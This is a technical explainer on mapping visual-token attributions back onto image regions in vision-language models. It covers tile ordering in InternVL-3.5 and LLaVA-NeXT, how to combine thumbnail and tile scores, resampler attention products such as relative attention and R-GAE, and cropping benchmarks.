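| InternVL-3.5 | 3 by 2 tiles and thumbnail | 1,536 + 256 = 1,792 | Tile by tile, thumbnail last | 31 × 31 (tiles), 94 × 63 (thumbnail) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 2 by 2 tiles and thumbnail | 576 + 1,536 + 32 newline = 2,144 | Thumbnail first, then rows across all tiles | 31 × 31 (tiles), 63 × 42 (thumbnail) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | One grid, 54 by 36 | 1,944 | Row by row | 28 × 28 |
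| Qwen3-VL | One grid, 47 by 31 | 1,457 | Row by row | 32 × 32 |

InternVL-3.5 and LLaVA-NeXT produce the same 48 by 32 grid of tile tokens for this photograph, but they list the tokens in different orders. A routine that draws a correct map for one model will scramble the map for the other without raising an error.

Tiled models, like single-grid models, have a pixel limit. Ge and colleagues tested models on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in high-resolution images. At the largest setting, the two Qwen models received the images at about their original size. InternVL3, with at most 12 tiles, received 2.8 times fewer pixels than the originals, so each tile token covered about 47 by 47 original pixels.

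Closed models may also use tiles, but their users can't see token scores. OpenAI counts GPT-5's image tokens by 512-pixel tile, and *VTCBench* uses this method to get 630 tokens for its images. The counting rules determine the cost of an image but don't show how the model arranges the tokens internally.

### From token number to place

For InternVL-3.5, the position of a token follows from the order of the tiles. Suppose the grid has *c* columns and *r* rows of tiles. Counting from 0, token *k* belongs to tile *t* and has number *u* within that tile:

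$$t = \lfloor k/256 \rfloor, \qquad u = k \bmod 256.$$

If *t* is less than *cr*, the token comes from a tile. Its column *C* and row *R* in the full grid of tile tokens are

$$C = 16\,(t \bmod c) + (u \bmod 16), \qquad R = 16\,\lfloor t/c \rfloor + \lfloor u/16 \rfloor.$$

In an original image of width *W* and height *H*, the token covers

$$\frac{W}{16c}\,C \le x < \frac{W}{16c}\,(C+1), \qquad \frac{H}{16r}\,R \le y < \frac{H}{16r}\,(R+1).$$

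If *t* equals *cr*, the token comes from the thumbnail. Its column is *u* mod 16, its row is ⌊*u*/16⌋, and it covers *W*/16 by *H*/16 original pixels.

The 1500 by 1000 photograph has the same aspect ratio as the 3 by 2 grid, so the code resizes it to 1344 by 896. Token 300 has *t* = 1 and *u* = 44, which places it in the second tile of the top row, at column 28 and row 2 of the full grid. It covers original pixels 875 to 906 horizontally and 63 to 94 vertically. Token 1600 belongs to the thumbnail, at column 0 and row 4, and covers original pixels 0 to 94 horizontally and 250 to 313 vertically.

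The first 1,536 scores are listed tile by tile, so 48 consecutive scores from one tile cover three of its rows, not one row of the photograph. Reshaping the scores directly into a table 48 columns wide and 32 rows high puts token 300 at column 12 and row 6, which is 500 pixels too far left and 125 pixels too low. Each tile becomes a band across the full width of the map, five and a third rows high. An object that fills a 6 by 6 block of tokens in one tile breaks into three pieces, each about 6 tokens wide and 2 high. The result can still be mistaken for a correct attention map, because those often have scattered bright spots too.

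The correct version separates the tiles before joining their rows. In NumPy, a Python library for numerical tables, with the scores in a one-dimensional array `s`:

```
tiles = s[:1536].reshape(2, 3, 16, 16)
tile_map = tiles.transpose(0, 2, 1, 3).reshape(32, 48)
thumb_map = s[1536:].reshape(16, 16)
```

The first line arranges the scores by tile row, tile column, token row and token column. The transpose moves the token row ahead of the tile column, so the final reshape joins each token row across neighbouring tiles. The direct reshape is correct only when the grid is one tile wide.

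For LLaVA-NeXT, the direct reshape works after the analyst removes the 576 thumbnail tokens at the start and the newline token at the end of each row. In the example, the token at row *R* and column *C* is token 576 + 49*R* + *C*. If the newlines stay in, each row shifts one column further right than the row above it, and the bottom row is off by 31 columns, or 969 pixels.

An analyst can check any of these formulas by changing a small square near the middle of one tile and recording which tokens change as they enter the language model. Only tokens from that tile and the thumbnail should differ, and the largest change within the tile should usually be at the predicted position. This test catches a wrong tile order, a missing newline, and swapped width and height, which are easy to miss when looking at the heat map.

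InternVL3.5-Flash chooses either 256 or 64 tokens separately for each tile, according to OpenGVLab, so dividing the token number by 256 can give the wrong tile. The analyst has to record each tile's token count and add up the counts to find where each tile starts. The map also has cells of two sizes, since a token from a 64-token tile covers twice the width and height of one from a 256-token tile.

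### Two scores for the same spot

In InternVL-3.5, thumbnail tokens line up exactly with the tile tokens because both grids cover the whole image. For the 1500 by 1000 photograph, each thumbnail token covers the area of six tile tokens, three across and two down. A cell is the area covered by one tile token. Suppose a cell's tile token has a score of 0.01 and the thumbnail token that covers the cell has a score of 0.03. The tile scores add up to 0.2 and the thumbnail scores to 0.6, with the remaining attribution on text tokens. The table compares five ways to draw the cell.

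| Rule | Value in the cell | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail only | 0.005 | The tile scores don't matter |
| Tiles only | 0.01 | The thumbnail scores don't matter |
| Add the views by area | 0.015 | The views share a scale, and a thumbnail score belongs evenly to the area under its token |
| Normalize each view, then average | 0.029 | The two views mattered equally |
| Show both | 0.01 and 0.03, on separate maps | None about how the views relate |

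Adding by area gives each of the six cells a sixth of the thumbnail token's score, so the cell whose tile token scores 0.01 receives 0.01 + 0.03/6 = 0.015. The token-to-patch matrix works here too, with one column per cell. A tile token's row has a single 1, and a thumbnail token's row has 1/6 in six columns. Every row sums to 1, so the map keeps the total attribution of 0.8. In LLaVA-NeXT, a thumbnail token covers two cells across and one and a third down, so each cell's share has to be proportional to its overlap with the token.

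A common mistake is to enlarge the thumbnail map to 48 by 32 with ordinary interpolation and add it to the tile map. Interpolation copies or blends values without dividing them, so the cell receives about 0.04. This multiplies the thumbnail's total attribution by six, or by 12 with 12 tiles, and the thumbnail dominates the picture as an artifact of the resizing.

Normalizing each view means dividing its scores by their total, or sometimes by their maximum. This helps when the two sets of scores have no common scale, but it hides how much each view mattered. If every thumbnail score in the example were ten times smaller, the normalized map would be the same.

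Adding scores by area makes sense for attention weights from one layer, because the tile and thumbnail weights share one total, and for integrated gradients, which divide up one change in output. It makes less sense for similarity scores, which have no total to preserve. Signed scores can also cancel. If a tile token supports an answer and the thumbnail token covering the same spot counts against it, the sum may be close to zero even though the spot mattered in both views.

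Showing both the tile and thumbnail maps, with the total attribution for each, is the safest choice for most purposes. In the example, the thumbnail supplies one seventh (14%) of the visual tokens, so if it receives a much larger share of the attribution, its tokens scored higher on average than the tile tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the model uses both views and relies more on the thumbnail to locate objects, so dropping either one by default is hard to justify. If a figure has room for only one map, adding the two by area loses less information than the other single-map rules.

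Studies differ in how they handle the two views. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* restricts InternVL-3.5 to a single view, which is reasonable because the study's images are small. With large images, using a single view could change the model's answer, and the map would then explain a different run from the one users see. Schaumlöffel and colleagues projected each object's outline onto both views. On average, the objects took up 10% of the tile tokens and 13% of the thumbnail tokens, which are coarser.

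For models that encode both a thumbnail and tiles, *FOCUS* (Zhong, Rosenthal et al., 2025) uses only the tile tokens, because they captured fine detail better in its tests. It finds the region relevant to a question by comparing the language model's stored vectors for the object's name with those for the image tokens, then smooths the resulting map with a Gaussian filter and reduces its resolution. Its formula places the tile tokens directly in a grid with roughly the image's proportions. As written, the formula doesn't account for newline tokens or removed padding, and it would scramble tokens stored tile by tile.

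Zhong and colleagues also note that the maps can contain strong spots unrelated to the object. To filter these out, they ask the model whether the object is present in each candidate region. The method raised accuracy on three fine-detail benchmarks by an average of 17% over the unmodified LLaVA-OneVision, a tiled model. This gain supports the whole procedure, including the check, but is little evidence of whether the tile map alone is accurate.

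Ge and colleagues also take the stored tokens for a region of an InternVL3 image from the tiles, not the thumbnail. This suits their question of whether the detailed tokens already contain the answer. An attribution study that did the same would miss any information about the region that the model got from the thumbnail.

### Tokens with no place in the image

The newline tokens in LLaVA-NeXT separate rows and don't correspond to any pixels. SmolVLM puts a marker with the row and column before each tile, and many models put markers at the start and end of the image. An attribution method can give a score to any of these tokens.

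Spreading a newline token's score over its row, or drawing it at the right-hand edge, would assign it a location it doesn't have. It is better to leave these tokens out of the map and report their total score separately, as with the filler tokens in LLaVA-1.5.

The share of attribution that newline tokens receive depends on the method. Integrated gradients multiply each token's gradient by the difference between its real vector and its baseline vector. If the baseline changes only the image and keeps the same newline vectors, that difference is zero, so every newline scores exactly zero. Attention weights, however, can be nonzero for newlines. A newline enters the language model as the same vector in every image, but it can absorb information from earlier tokens as it passes through the layers. An answer that attends to a newline in a later layer may therefore be using image content, and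 the attention weight doesn't show which part.

### Objects that cross a tile border

In the 1500 by 1000 photograph, InternVL-3.5 puts tile borders at 500 and 1000 pixels across and 500 pixels down. An object centred 500 pixels across is split in two, and the encoder processes the halves separately. A 100 by 100 pixel object placed at random would cross at least one border 24% of the time, and a 300 by 300 pixel object would do so 71% of the time.

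The tokens on the two sides of a tile border come from different contexts. Half a face beside an edge may produce different features from the same half in a complete face, so the tiling can cause a step in the heat map at a border. The halves may also be far apart in the token sequence. At the left edge of the photograph, the tokens just above and just below the horizontal border are numbers 240 and 768, while vertical neighbours inside a tile are 16 apart. Ge and colleagues report that InternVL3 takes each token's position from its place in the sequence, while the Qwen models use the image row and column. The thumbnail shows the language model the whole object, though with fewer tokens.

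Smoothing the joined map hides a step at a border without correcting it. Moving the borders can show whether they caused a bright spot. An analyst can add 100 columns of filler to the left of the photograph in one run and to the right in another. Both padded images are 1600 by 1000 pixels, so the code still chooses a 3 by 2 grid and the same scale, but the borders shift by 100 pixels relative to the photograph. If a bright spot moves with the border instead of staying on the object, the border probably caused it. The model's answer should be the same in both runs, because otherwise the two maps explain different outputs.

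### Maps computed on separate blocks

An analyst can get a finer map from a model that has no tiling of its own by running it on parts of the image and joining the results. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) used a model's own attention or gradients to choose a region, then gave the model an enlarged crop of that region along with the original image. For the 191 questions of V\*, whose images average 2246 by 1582 pixels, they first divided each image into blocks smaller than 1024 by 1024 pixels, computed a map for each block, and joined the maps before choosing the crop.

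They tested three kinds of map. Relative attention divides the attention map for the question by the map for a generic instruction to describe the image. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies attention by its positive gradients. The third kind uses gradients at the input pixels. The table gives accuracy on V\* in percent.

| Map used to choose the crop | LLaVA-1.5, with blocks | LLaVA-1.5, without | InstructBLIP, with blocks | InstructBLIP, without |
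|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative attention | 62.30 | 47.64 | 42.41 | 38.74 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 57.07 | 49.74 | 37.70 | 42.41 |
| Gradients at the pixels | 46.07 | 45.03 | 37.17 | 42.41 |

Without any crop, LLaVA-1.5 scored 42.41% and InstructBLIP 35.60%. Computing the map in blocks gave LLaVA-1.5 with relative attention 28 more correct answers out of 191, and InstructBLIP with gradient-weighted attention nine fewer. The loss of nine is small for a benchmark of this size, but pixel gradients had a similar loss of ten.

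The gain for LLaVA-1.5 is expected, because blocks give a finer grid. An average V\* image divides into about 3 by 2 blocks, so a token covers roughly 31 by 33 original pixels in a block, compared with 94 by 94 in the padded whole image. But the model runs on each block separately and has to attend somewhere in every one, so a block without the object can produce a peak as strong as the correct one. Relative attention was the only kind of map that gained from blocks in both models, possibly because dividing by a second map puts the blocks on a more similar scale. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for LLaVA-1.5's gain with gradient-weighted attention.

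These results apply only partly to models with built-in tiling. In the block experiment, the language model processes each block separately while the maps are being made, whereas InternVL-3.5 and LLaVA-NeXT process all the tiles in one run, so their attention weights already share a scale. The accuracy figures also measure whether a crop helped, and for that the map only has to point to roughly the right region.

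Zhang and colleagues applied relative attention to LLaVA-NeXT, where it raised accuracy from 58.11% to 61.78% on V\* and from 65.17% to 68.65% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The V\* gain amounts to seven questions. They don't explain how they placed the tile, thumbnail and newline tokens on the image, so the result isn't evidence for any particular rule for combining the views.

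## Resamplers with learned queries

A resampler's query tokens have no fixed region of the image, because the patches they draw on change from image to image. An analyst therefore can't work out a token's region from its index, as they could with merged or tiled tokens. To make a spatial map, researchers have to estimate the token-to-patch matrix separately for each image, usually from the attention weights inside the resampler.

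### How a resampler computes its tokens

The simplest resampler is one layer of cross-attention. *MS-Resampler* (2026), which proposes a more elaborate design, gives the plain version as

$$K = XW_K,\qquad V = XW_V,\qquad Y = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}}\right)V.$$

Each row of *X* is a patch vector, and each row of *Q* is a learned query of length *c*. The layer multiplies every patch vector by two learned matrices to get a key and a value. It takes the dot product of each query with each key, and the softmax turns each query's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Each row of *Y* is a query token, the weighted sum of all the values. The softmax weights form a table with one row per query token and one column per patch, so they are the natural candidate for the token-to-patch matrix *M*. Qwen-VL, an early member of the Qwen family, uses a single layer of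 this kind, according to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025).

The Q-Former repeats this step and lets the queries exchange information. In *Slot-VLM*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024) describe BLIP-2's queries as first gathering patch features by cross-attention, then sharing information by self-attention, and then passing through a small feed-forward network. BLIP-2's released code puts self-attention first in each block, but the queries contain nothing from the image until the first cross-attention, so they can share image information only after that. Six of the Q-Former's layers contain cross-attention, each with 12 heads, which are parallel copies of the computation with their own learned weights. One image therefore produces 72 tables of attention weights, and any single matrix *M* is either selected from them or averaged over them.

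*Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026) describes the Perceiver resampler as a stack of layers that each consist of cross-attention and a two-layer network, with the queries included among the keys and values. The resampler has no separate self-attention step. A query can attend to patches and to other queries in the same step, so its weights on the patches sum to less than 1. If a query puts 0.6 of its weight on queries, its row over the patches sums to 0.4. The analyst must either rescale that row, which hides the mixing between queries, or leave it alone, which lowers the total of the map.

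### Why a query token has no built-in place

A learned query is the same vector for every image, while the keys come from the image. If a query scores highly against the keys of wheel-like patches, it will put high attention weights on wheels wherever they appear, so the 7th query might draw on the top left of one photograph and the bottom right of the next.

Cross-attention also ignores the order of the patches. Let *P* be a matrix that shuffles the rows of *X*. The keys become *PK*, the values become *PV*, and the output is

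$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}P^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}}\right)PV = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}}\right)P^{\top}PV = Y,$$

because shuffling and then unshuffling changes nothing. The layer produces the same query tokens from the patches in any order. Position can still reach the tokens through the patches' position vectors, and probes can measure how much of it survives. But nothing in the resampler's structure ties a token to a place.

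The numbering of the queries has no spatial meaning either. *DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) displays 64 query tokens as an 8 by 8 array and refers to them by row and column, but these positions are only labels. Two neighbours in the array can take information from opposite corners of the image.

Laurençon and colleagues note that several papers criticized the Perceiver resampler for making poor use of an image's two-dimensional structure, and that MiniCPM-V 2.6 addressed this by adding two-dimensional position vectors to its 64 queries. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) keeps this design. The position vectors may lead each query to favour one region, but the softmax still covers every patch, so an analyst would have to check the weights before treating the queries as a grid. MiniCPM-V 4.5 also compresses six video frames of 448 by 448 pixels into 64 tokens. With 14-pixel patches, each row of *M*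 then has 6,144 entries, and one token can mix content from all six frames.

### Multiplying two sets of attention weights

Zhang and colleagues, whose block experiment on V\* appeared in the section on tiles, build their maps in a way that works with or without a resampler:

1. They run the model on an image and a question, up to the position where the answer starts. In each layer of the language model, they record the attention weights from that position to the visual tokens and average them over the heads. They call this the answer-to-token attention.
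2. In each cross-attention layer of the connector, they record the weights from each query to the patches, again averaged over heads. This is the token-to-image attention. For LLaVA-1.5, which has no queries, they use the identity matrix.
3. They multiply the two.

In the notation of the composed map, the result for language-model layer *m* and connector layer *k* is

$$p^{(m,k)} = a^{(m)}M^{(k)}.$$

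Each pair of a language-model layer and a connector layer gives its own map. InstructBLIP has 32 language-model layers and six connector layers with cross-attention, so one answer has 192 maps. Zhang and colleagues chose a pair using a small held-out sample of TextVQA questions. For InstructBLIP, they chose layer 15 of the language model and layer 2 of the connector, counting from 0. The resulting map leaves out whatever the queries gather in the connector's three later cross-attention layers.

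A known weakness of the product alone is that some tokens receive heavy attention regardless of the question. Relative attention corrects for this by dividing each patch's value by its value in a map computed with the instruction "Write a general description of the image."

Suppose three query tokens receive attention of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the answer position under the real question, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 under the generic instruction. The first three rows of the table are the token-to-patch matrix.

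| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Query 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Query 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Composed map, real question | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Composed map, generic instruction | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Relative attention | 0.88 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

For patch 1, the composed value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.35. The composed map peaks there, but the relative map peaks at patch 2 because the question raised the attention on query 2 and lowered it on query 1. Division also discards the size of the scores. Patch 3 has the lowest value in the composed map but the second highest in the relative one. Two patches with values of only 0.002 under the question and 0.001 under the instruction would each score 2.0, higher than every other patch.

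When *M* is the same under both prompts, the relative score of a patch is a weighted average of the tokens' own ratios:

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i M_{ij}}{\sum_i a'_i M_{ij}} = \frac{\sum_i \left(a'_i M_{ij}\right)\frac{a_i}{a'_i}}{\sum_i a'_i M_{ij}},$$

where *a′* is the attention under the generic instruction. In the example the three token ratios are 0.83, 1.5 and 1, so no patch can score below 0.83 or above 1.5. The resampler pulls the patch scores together, and patch 2 reaches only 1.15 even though query 2 gained half as much attention again.

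### The gradient-weighted variant

The other version replaces the generic prompt with gradients. Zhang and colleagues take the log-probability of the answer's most likely first word and compute how fast it changes with each attention weight. They set negative gradients to zero, multiply each weight by its gradient, do the same for the connector's weights, and multiply the two tables. They drop negative gradients because attention to those tokens would make the model less certain, so the tokens are probably distractions. As a result, the map can't show evidence against the answer. It also covers only the first word, or part of a word, which matters when the answer is a long number or a name.

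If the gradients for the three tokens in the example were −1, 2 and 1, the weighted attention would be 0, 0.6 and 0.2. Leaving the connector's table unweighted, to keep the arithmetic short, gives a map of 0.08, 0.38, 0.16 and 0.18. Query 1, which received the most attention, no longer contributes.

Gradients on the connector's weights add some information that the plain product ignores. In a one-layer resampler, the gradient for the weight from query *i* to patch *j* is the dot product of the patch's value vector with the gradient that reaches the query token, so it reflects the content the patch contributes as well as the weight on it. But this gradient already includes how strongly the answer depends on the token, so multiplying it by the weighted answer-to-token attention counts that dependence twice and exaggerates the influence of the most important tokens on the map.

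*ViCrop* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) applied an earlier version of this product to BLIP-2. It averaged the gradient-weighted tables over all layers and heads before multiplying, so there was no need to choose a layer.

### What the map inherits from the resampler

Now suppose all three queries in the example have the same row, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The composed map for attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For attributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it is the same. In symbols, if every row equals *r*, then

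$$p = \sum_i a_i r = \Big(\sum_i a_i\Big) r,$$

and the attributions affect only the overall brightness. The map would show a clear peak at patch 1 for any question and any attribution method. Relative attention handles this case more honestly. Dividing one multiple of *r* by another gives a flat map, which at least doesn't invent a location.

In practice, the rows partly overlap. When the attributions are nonnegative and sum to 1, the composed map is a weighted average of the rows, so each patch's value lies between the smallest and largest entries in its column. In the first example, patch 3 has entries of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so its value can't exceed 0.2, even if the answer depended entirely on something in that patch. A region that no query attends to will be dark on every composed map, even if the answer used information about it that the vision encoder had moved to other patches.

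By the same reasoning, an analyst can check how much the maps can differ before reading any of them. The distance between two rows of *M* is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. It is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that share no patch. The largest distance between any two rows limits the distance between the maps for any two sets of attributions. In the example it is 0.6, between queries 1 and 3. If it were 0.05, at most 5% of the weight could move between the maps for any two questions, and the hot spots would barely depend on the question.

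The number of visual tokens also limits how much detail the language model's attention can add to the map. InstructBLIP's map has 256 squares, one for each patch in a 16 by 16 grid, but the attention supplies only 32 numbers, one per token. Any finer detail comes from the resampler's weights.

### R-GAE: tracing relevance through the layers

The attention product uses one layer of the connector and one of the language model. Yao and colleagues designed R-GAE to follow relevance through all of them. It adapts GAE (Generic Attention Explainability), an earlier method for transformers that classify their inputs, to models that generate text. For each attention layer, it computes a table of gradient-weighted attention and adds it to a running relevance matrix *R*:

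$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R.$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. *R* starts as the identity matrix, so each token is at first relevant only to itself. After two layers it equals

$$(I+\bar{A}_2)(I+\bar{A}_1) = I + \bar{A}_1 + \bar{A}_2 + \bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1.$$

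The last term accounts for indirect attention. If token A attended to token B in the second layer, and B had attended to token C in the first layer, some relevance passes from A to C. Cross-attention layers follow a similar rule, with separate matrices for queries and patches.

In the earlier example, suppose that query 1 attends to query 2 after both have gathered information from the patches, with a gradient-weighted value of 0.5. The update adds half of row 2 to row 1, which changes row 1 from 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.65, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15. After row 1 is rescaled to sum to 1, patch 2's share of query 1 is 0.33, up from 0.2. A map that used only the cross-attention weights would not include this increase.

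Yao and colleagues compute one relevance table from the generated words to the query tokens and another from the query tokens to the patches, then multiply the two to get a composed map. For a whole sentence, they average over the words. They compute every model's map for the same reference description, so that differences between maps come from the models rather than from different captions. For pooling connectors, they split each token's score evenly over the patches in its block, which is equivalent to applying the token-to-patch matrix for average pooling.

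They compared R-GAE with raw attention on one image. The raw map highlighted an unrelated patch of sky, and they traced most of the error to the last layer of the language model, where the tokens had already absorbed a lot of information from one another. The two methods gave similar query-to-patch maps, but the Q-Former they tested has only one cross-attention layer, so that agreement may not extend to BLIP-2's Q-Former, which has six. The comparison also doesn't test Zhang and colleagues' maps, which use a middle layer of the language model instead of the last.

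### What these products leave out

Attention weights describe how a query divides its attention among patches, but how much each patch adds to the token also depends on the length and direction of its value vector. A patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 adds more than one with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 1. Patch tokens with unusually large norms could cause such mismatches between weight and contribution. Averaging the weights over heads loses more information, because the heads carry different content.

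Part of a query token comes from the learned query, not from any patch, because the resampler adds each step's result to the query's current vector. The learned query is the same for every image, and *M* has no column for it.

The queries mix through self-attention in the Q-Former and inside the cross-attention in the Perceiver resampler. The plain product ignores this mixing. R-GAE follows it approximately, because the "+ *I*" in its update assumes that the old vector and the newly attended content have fixed relative sizes, although these vary, and because R-GAE skips the feed-forward networks.

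Neither method accounts for mixing inside the vision encoder, since both stop at the patch vectors that enter the connector.

The language model also mixes tokens. By layer 15, the vector at a visual token's position contains information from earlier positions, so attention to that position isn't purely attention to the original query token. The FlanT5 version of BLIP-2 mixes tokens more, because its language model has an encoder that combines the visual tokens with the question before the answer position attends to any of them. Flamingo-style models avoid most of this problem because their text positions get image information only through extra cross-attention layers, which read the resampler's output directly. Laurençon and colleagues place these layers after every fourth block of the language model.

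Yao and colleagues mention that InstructBLIP integrates instructions into the alignment of image and text. It does this by feeding the question into the Q-Former, where the queries can attend to it, so the rows of *M* depend on the question. Zhang and colleagues write the token-to-image attention as a function of the image alone, which suits BLIP-2 better than InstructBLIP. In InstructBLIP, the two prompts compared in a relative map may change both what the queries collect and which tokens the language model attends to, and the bound on relative attention no longer holds.

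### How different the queries are in practice

Composed maps depend on the rows of *M* differing from one another, and the two studies that examined these rows found a lot of repetition. Yao and colleagues drew R-GAE maps for a Q-Former that compresses 576 patches into 64 tokens. In a photograph of remote controls, two of the tokens were nearly identical, and both focused on the bottom-right panel of the right-hand remote. No token kept the detail "purple and red buttons", which the description mentioned, and the final map highlighted the wrong patches. With a one-to-one connector or average pooling, the map highlighted the correct remote. The Q-Former did better on another photograph, where one token focused on a Nissan truck and the final map was sound.

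Xu and colleagues plotted the raw attention of BLIP-2's 32 queries in all 12 heads for two images. A query often attended to different regions in different heads, and within a head only a few queries usually received most of the information. They found no obvious evidence that the queries had specialized in separate objects or concepts. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, describe tokens that respond to zebras, grassland or a skateboard. The difference may come from the method, since R-GAE weights attention by gradients from a caption that names those objects, or from the models, since Yao and colleagues trained their own two-layer Q-Former. Both teams judged the maps by eye and were proposing alternatives to the Q-Former.

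Two queries can attend to the same patches because the softmax normalizes each query's weights over the patches separately. Xu and colleagues instead use slot attention, which normalizes over the queries, so that the queries compete for each patch. Their maps show better separated regions, and the separation increased after they trained the module together with the language model.

Yao and colleagues also trained models that differed only in the connector, using LLaVA-1.5's training data. The table gives some of their results, with 144 tokens for both the Q-Former and pooling.

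| Connector | Visual tokens | Locating a described object (RefCOCO) | TextVQA | VizWiz | Average over six spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one projection | 576 | 46.9 | 58.4 | 50.2 | 56.4 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 15.1 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 40.9 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 43.4 | 56.2 | 49.7 | 56.0 |

The Q-Former model did slightly better than the others on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and much worse at locating objects. This fits the idea that its tokens lose information about location. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that pooling has an advantage when training data and computing power are limited, and that the choice of connector tends to matter little when they are abundant. The scores in the table also measure what the language model can do with the tokens. A composed map could correctly show where each token's information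 came from even if the tokens no longer encoded the location.

### Attention inside the answer box

Zhang and colleagues tested their maps against human annotations on TextVQA, which includes a box around the text that answers each question. They added up the relative attention inside the box and divided it by the average total for all other boxes of that size in the image. A ratio of 1 means that the answer box got the same relative attention as an average box. Across 4,370 questions, the average ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers for BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5. It was similarly high for questions that the models answered wrongly.

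For BLIP-2 and Qwen-VL, this rules out the worst case for composed maps, in which all rows of *M* are identical. Relative attention would then be flat and the ratio would be exactly 1. The rows must therefore differ enough to carry some information about where the answer is.

The ratio is a weak test in other ways. Its baseline includes every box of the right size, even those over sky and blank walls. A question about text may raise attention to all the text in a picture compared with a generic description, and a map that highlighted every sign would score above 1 without singling out the right one. A box with a high ratio can also hold a small share of the total relative attention. At a ratio of 3, a box that covers 0.5% of the image, the upper limit for the "small" group of questions, holds only about 1.5%. On InstructBLIP's 16 by 16 grid, such a box is little more than one patch.

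The finding about wrong answers also limits how much the maps can help a user decide whether to trust an answer. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the models find the right region but can't make out the detail. If they are right, a hot spot on the right sign doesn't indicate that the model read the sign correctly.

### What cropping gains measure

The best-known evidence for these maps comes from using them to zoom in. The cropping method ViCrop slides windows of several sizes over the map and enlarges the region with the strongest scores relative to its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues also chose crops with tools that don't use the model's internal states. These were the segmentation model SAM, the object detector YOLO, and CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. The table gives accuracy on TextVQA in percent.

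| Source of the crop | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.80 | 33.48 |
| Relative attention | 55.17 | 45.44 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.06 | 45.71 |
| SAM | 49.42 | 39.23 |
| YOLO | 48.84 | 36.49 |
| CLIP | 48.55 | 39.61 |

A third internal map, which uses gradients at the pixels and needs no token-to-patch matrix, also raised accuracy in both models.

Part of the gain comes from magnification. CLIP has no access to InstructBLIP's attention, yet it raised InstructBLIP's accuracy by 6.13 points, about half of the 11.96 points from relative attention. The difference between relative attention and the best outside tool is therefore better evidence than the full gain that the maps locate something. This difference is nearly the same for the two models, at 5.83 points for InstructBLIP and 5.75 for LLaVA-1.5.

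Cropping around the human-drawn box for the answer gives an upper reference. It raises InstructBLIP's accuracy from about 33% to 61% and LLaVA-1.5's from about 47% to 64%, averaged over the three answer-size groups that Zhang and colleagues report. Relative attention achieved a little over 40% of that gain in both models. InstructBLIP's map passes through a resampler and LLaVA-1.5's doesn't, so composing attention through the resampler caused no obvious loss on this test.

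But the test tolerates small errors in the map. InstructBLIP takes 224 by 224 pixel inputs, and the windows are one to two times as wide and high, measured in pixels of the original image. On a 1024 by 768 photograph, they cover between 6% and 26% of the picture. The smallest window is 3.5 patches wide and nearly 5 high, so a map could be a patch or two off and still produce a useful crop.

Cropping also favors maps that show where the answer is, even when the model used a different part of the image. If a model reads the wrong sign and answers confidently, a faithful map would highlight that sign and lead to a bad crop, so it would score worse than an unfaithful map that highlighted the right sign.

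The gain also depends on the language model. Zhang and colleagues say that LLaVA-1.5 benefits more than InstructBLIP and suggest that InstructBLIP's language model, which its makers never fine-tuned, can't use the extra tokens as well. In their results, LLaVA-1.5 gained more on V\* and on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, but InstructBLIP gained more on TextVQA.

### Which layers to use

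Choosing layers on a sample of TextVQA questions could tune the method to that benchmark, where it scores well, so Zhang and colleagues also tried averaging the maps over all layers. They write that relative attention hardly changed and that gradient-weighted attention lost about 3.5 points, but their table for this comparison shows no loss near 3.5 points. In the table, gradient-weighted attention gained 0.20 points in LLaVA-1.5 and lost 0.73 in InstructBLIP, while relative attention gained 0.28 and lost 1.04 in the same models. If the table is right, averaging is a reasonable default, and the crops depend little on the layer. This may be due as much to the large windows as to agreement between the layers' maps.

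Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, argue against using a fixed layer because the best choice varies with the model and the dataset. They also question whether any single layer is free of distracting bright spots. They marked these spots and the relevant region in 1,000 TextVQA images and measured LLaVA-1.5's attention to both in each of its 32 layers. Attention to the relevant region rose gradually with depth, but attention to the distracting spots stayed high throughout, so averaging over layers wouldn't remove them.

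The proposed remedy subtracts an early layer's attention map from that of a late layer, always layer 28. For each image, the method picks the early layer whose map differs most from the late map, but without restrictions it nearly always picks layer 2. With this method, LLaVA scored 59.86% on TextVQA, against 57.21% for the unmodified model.

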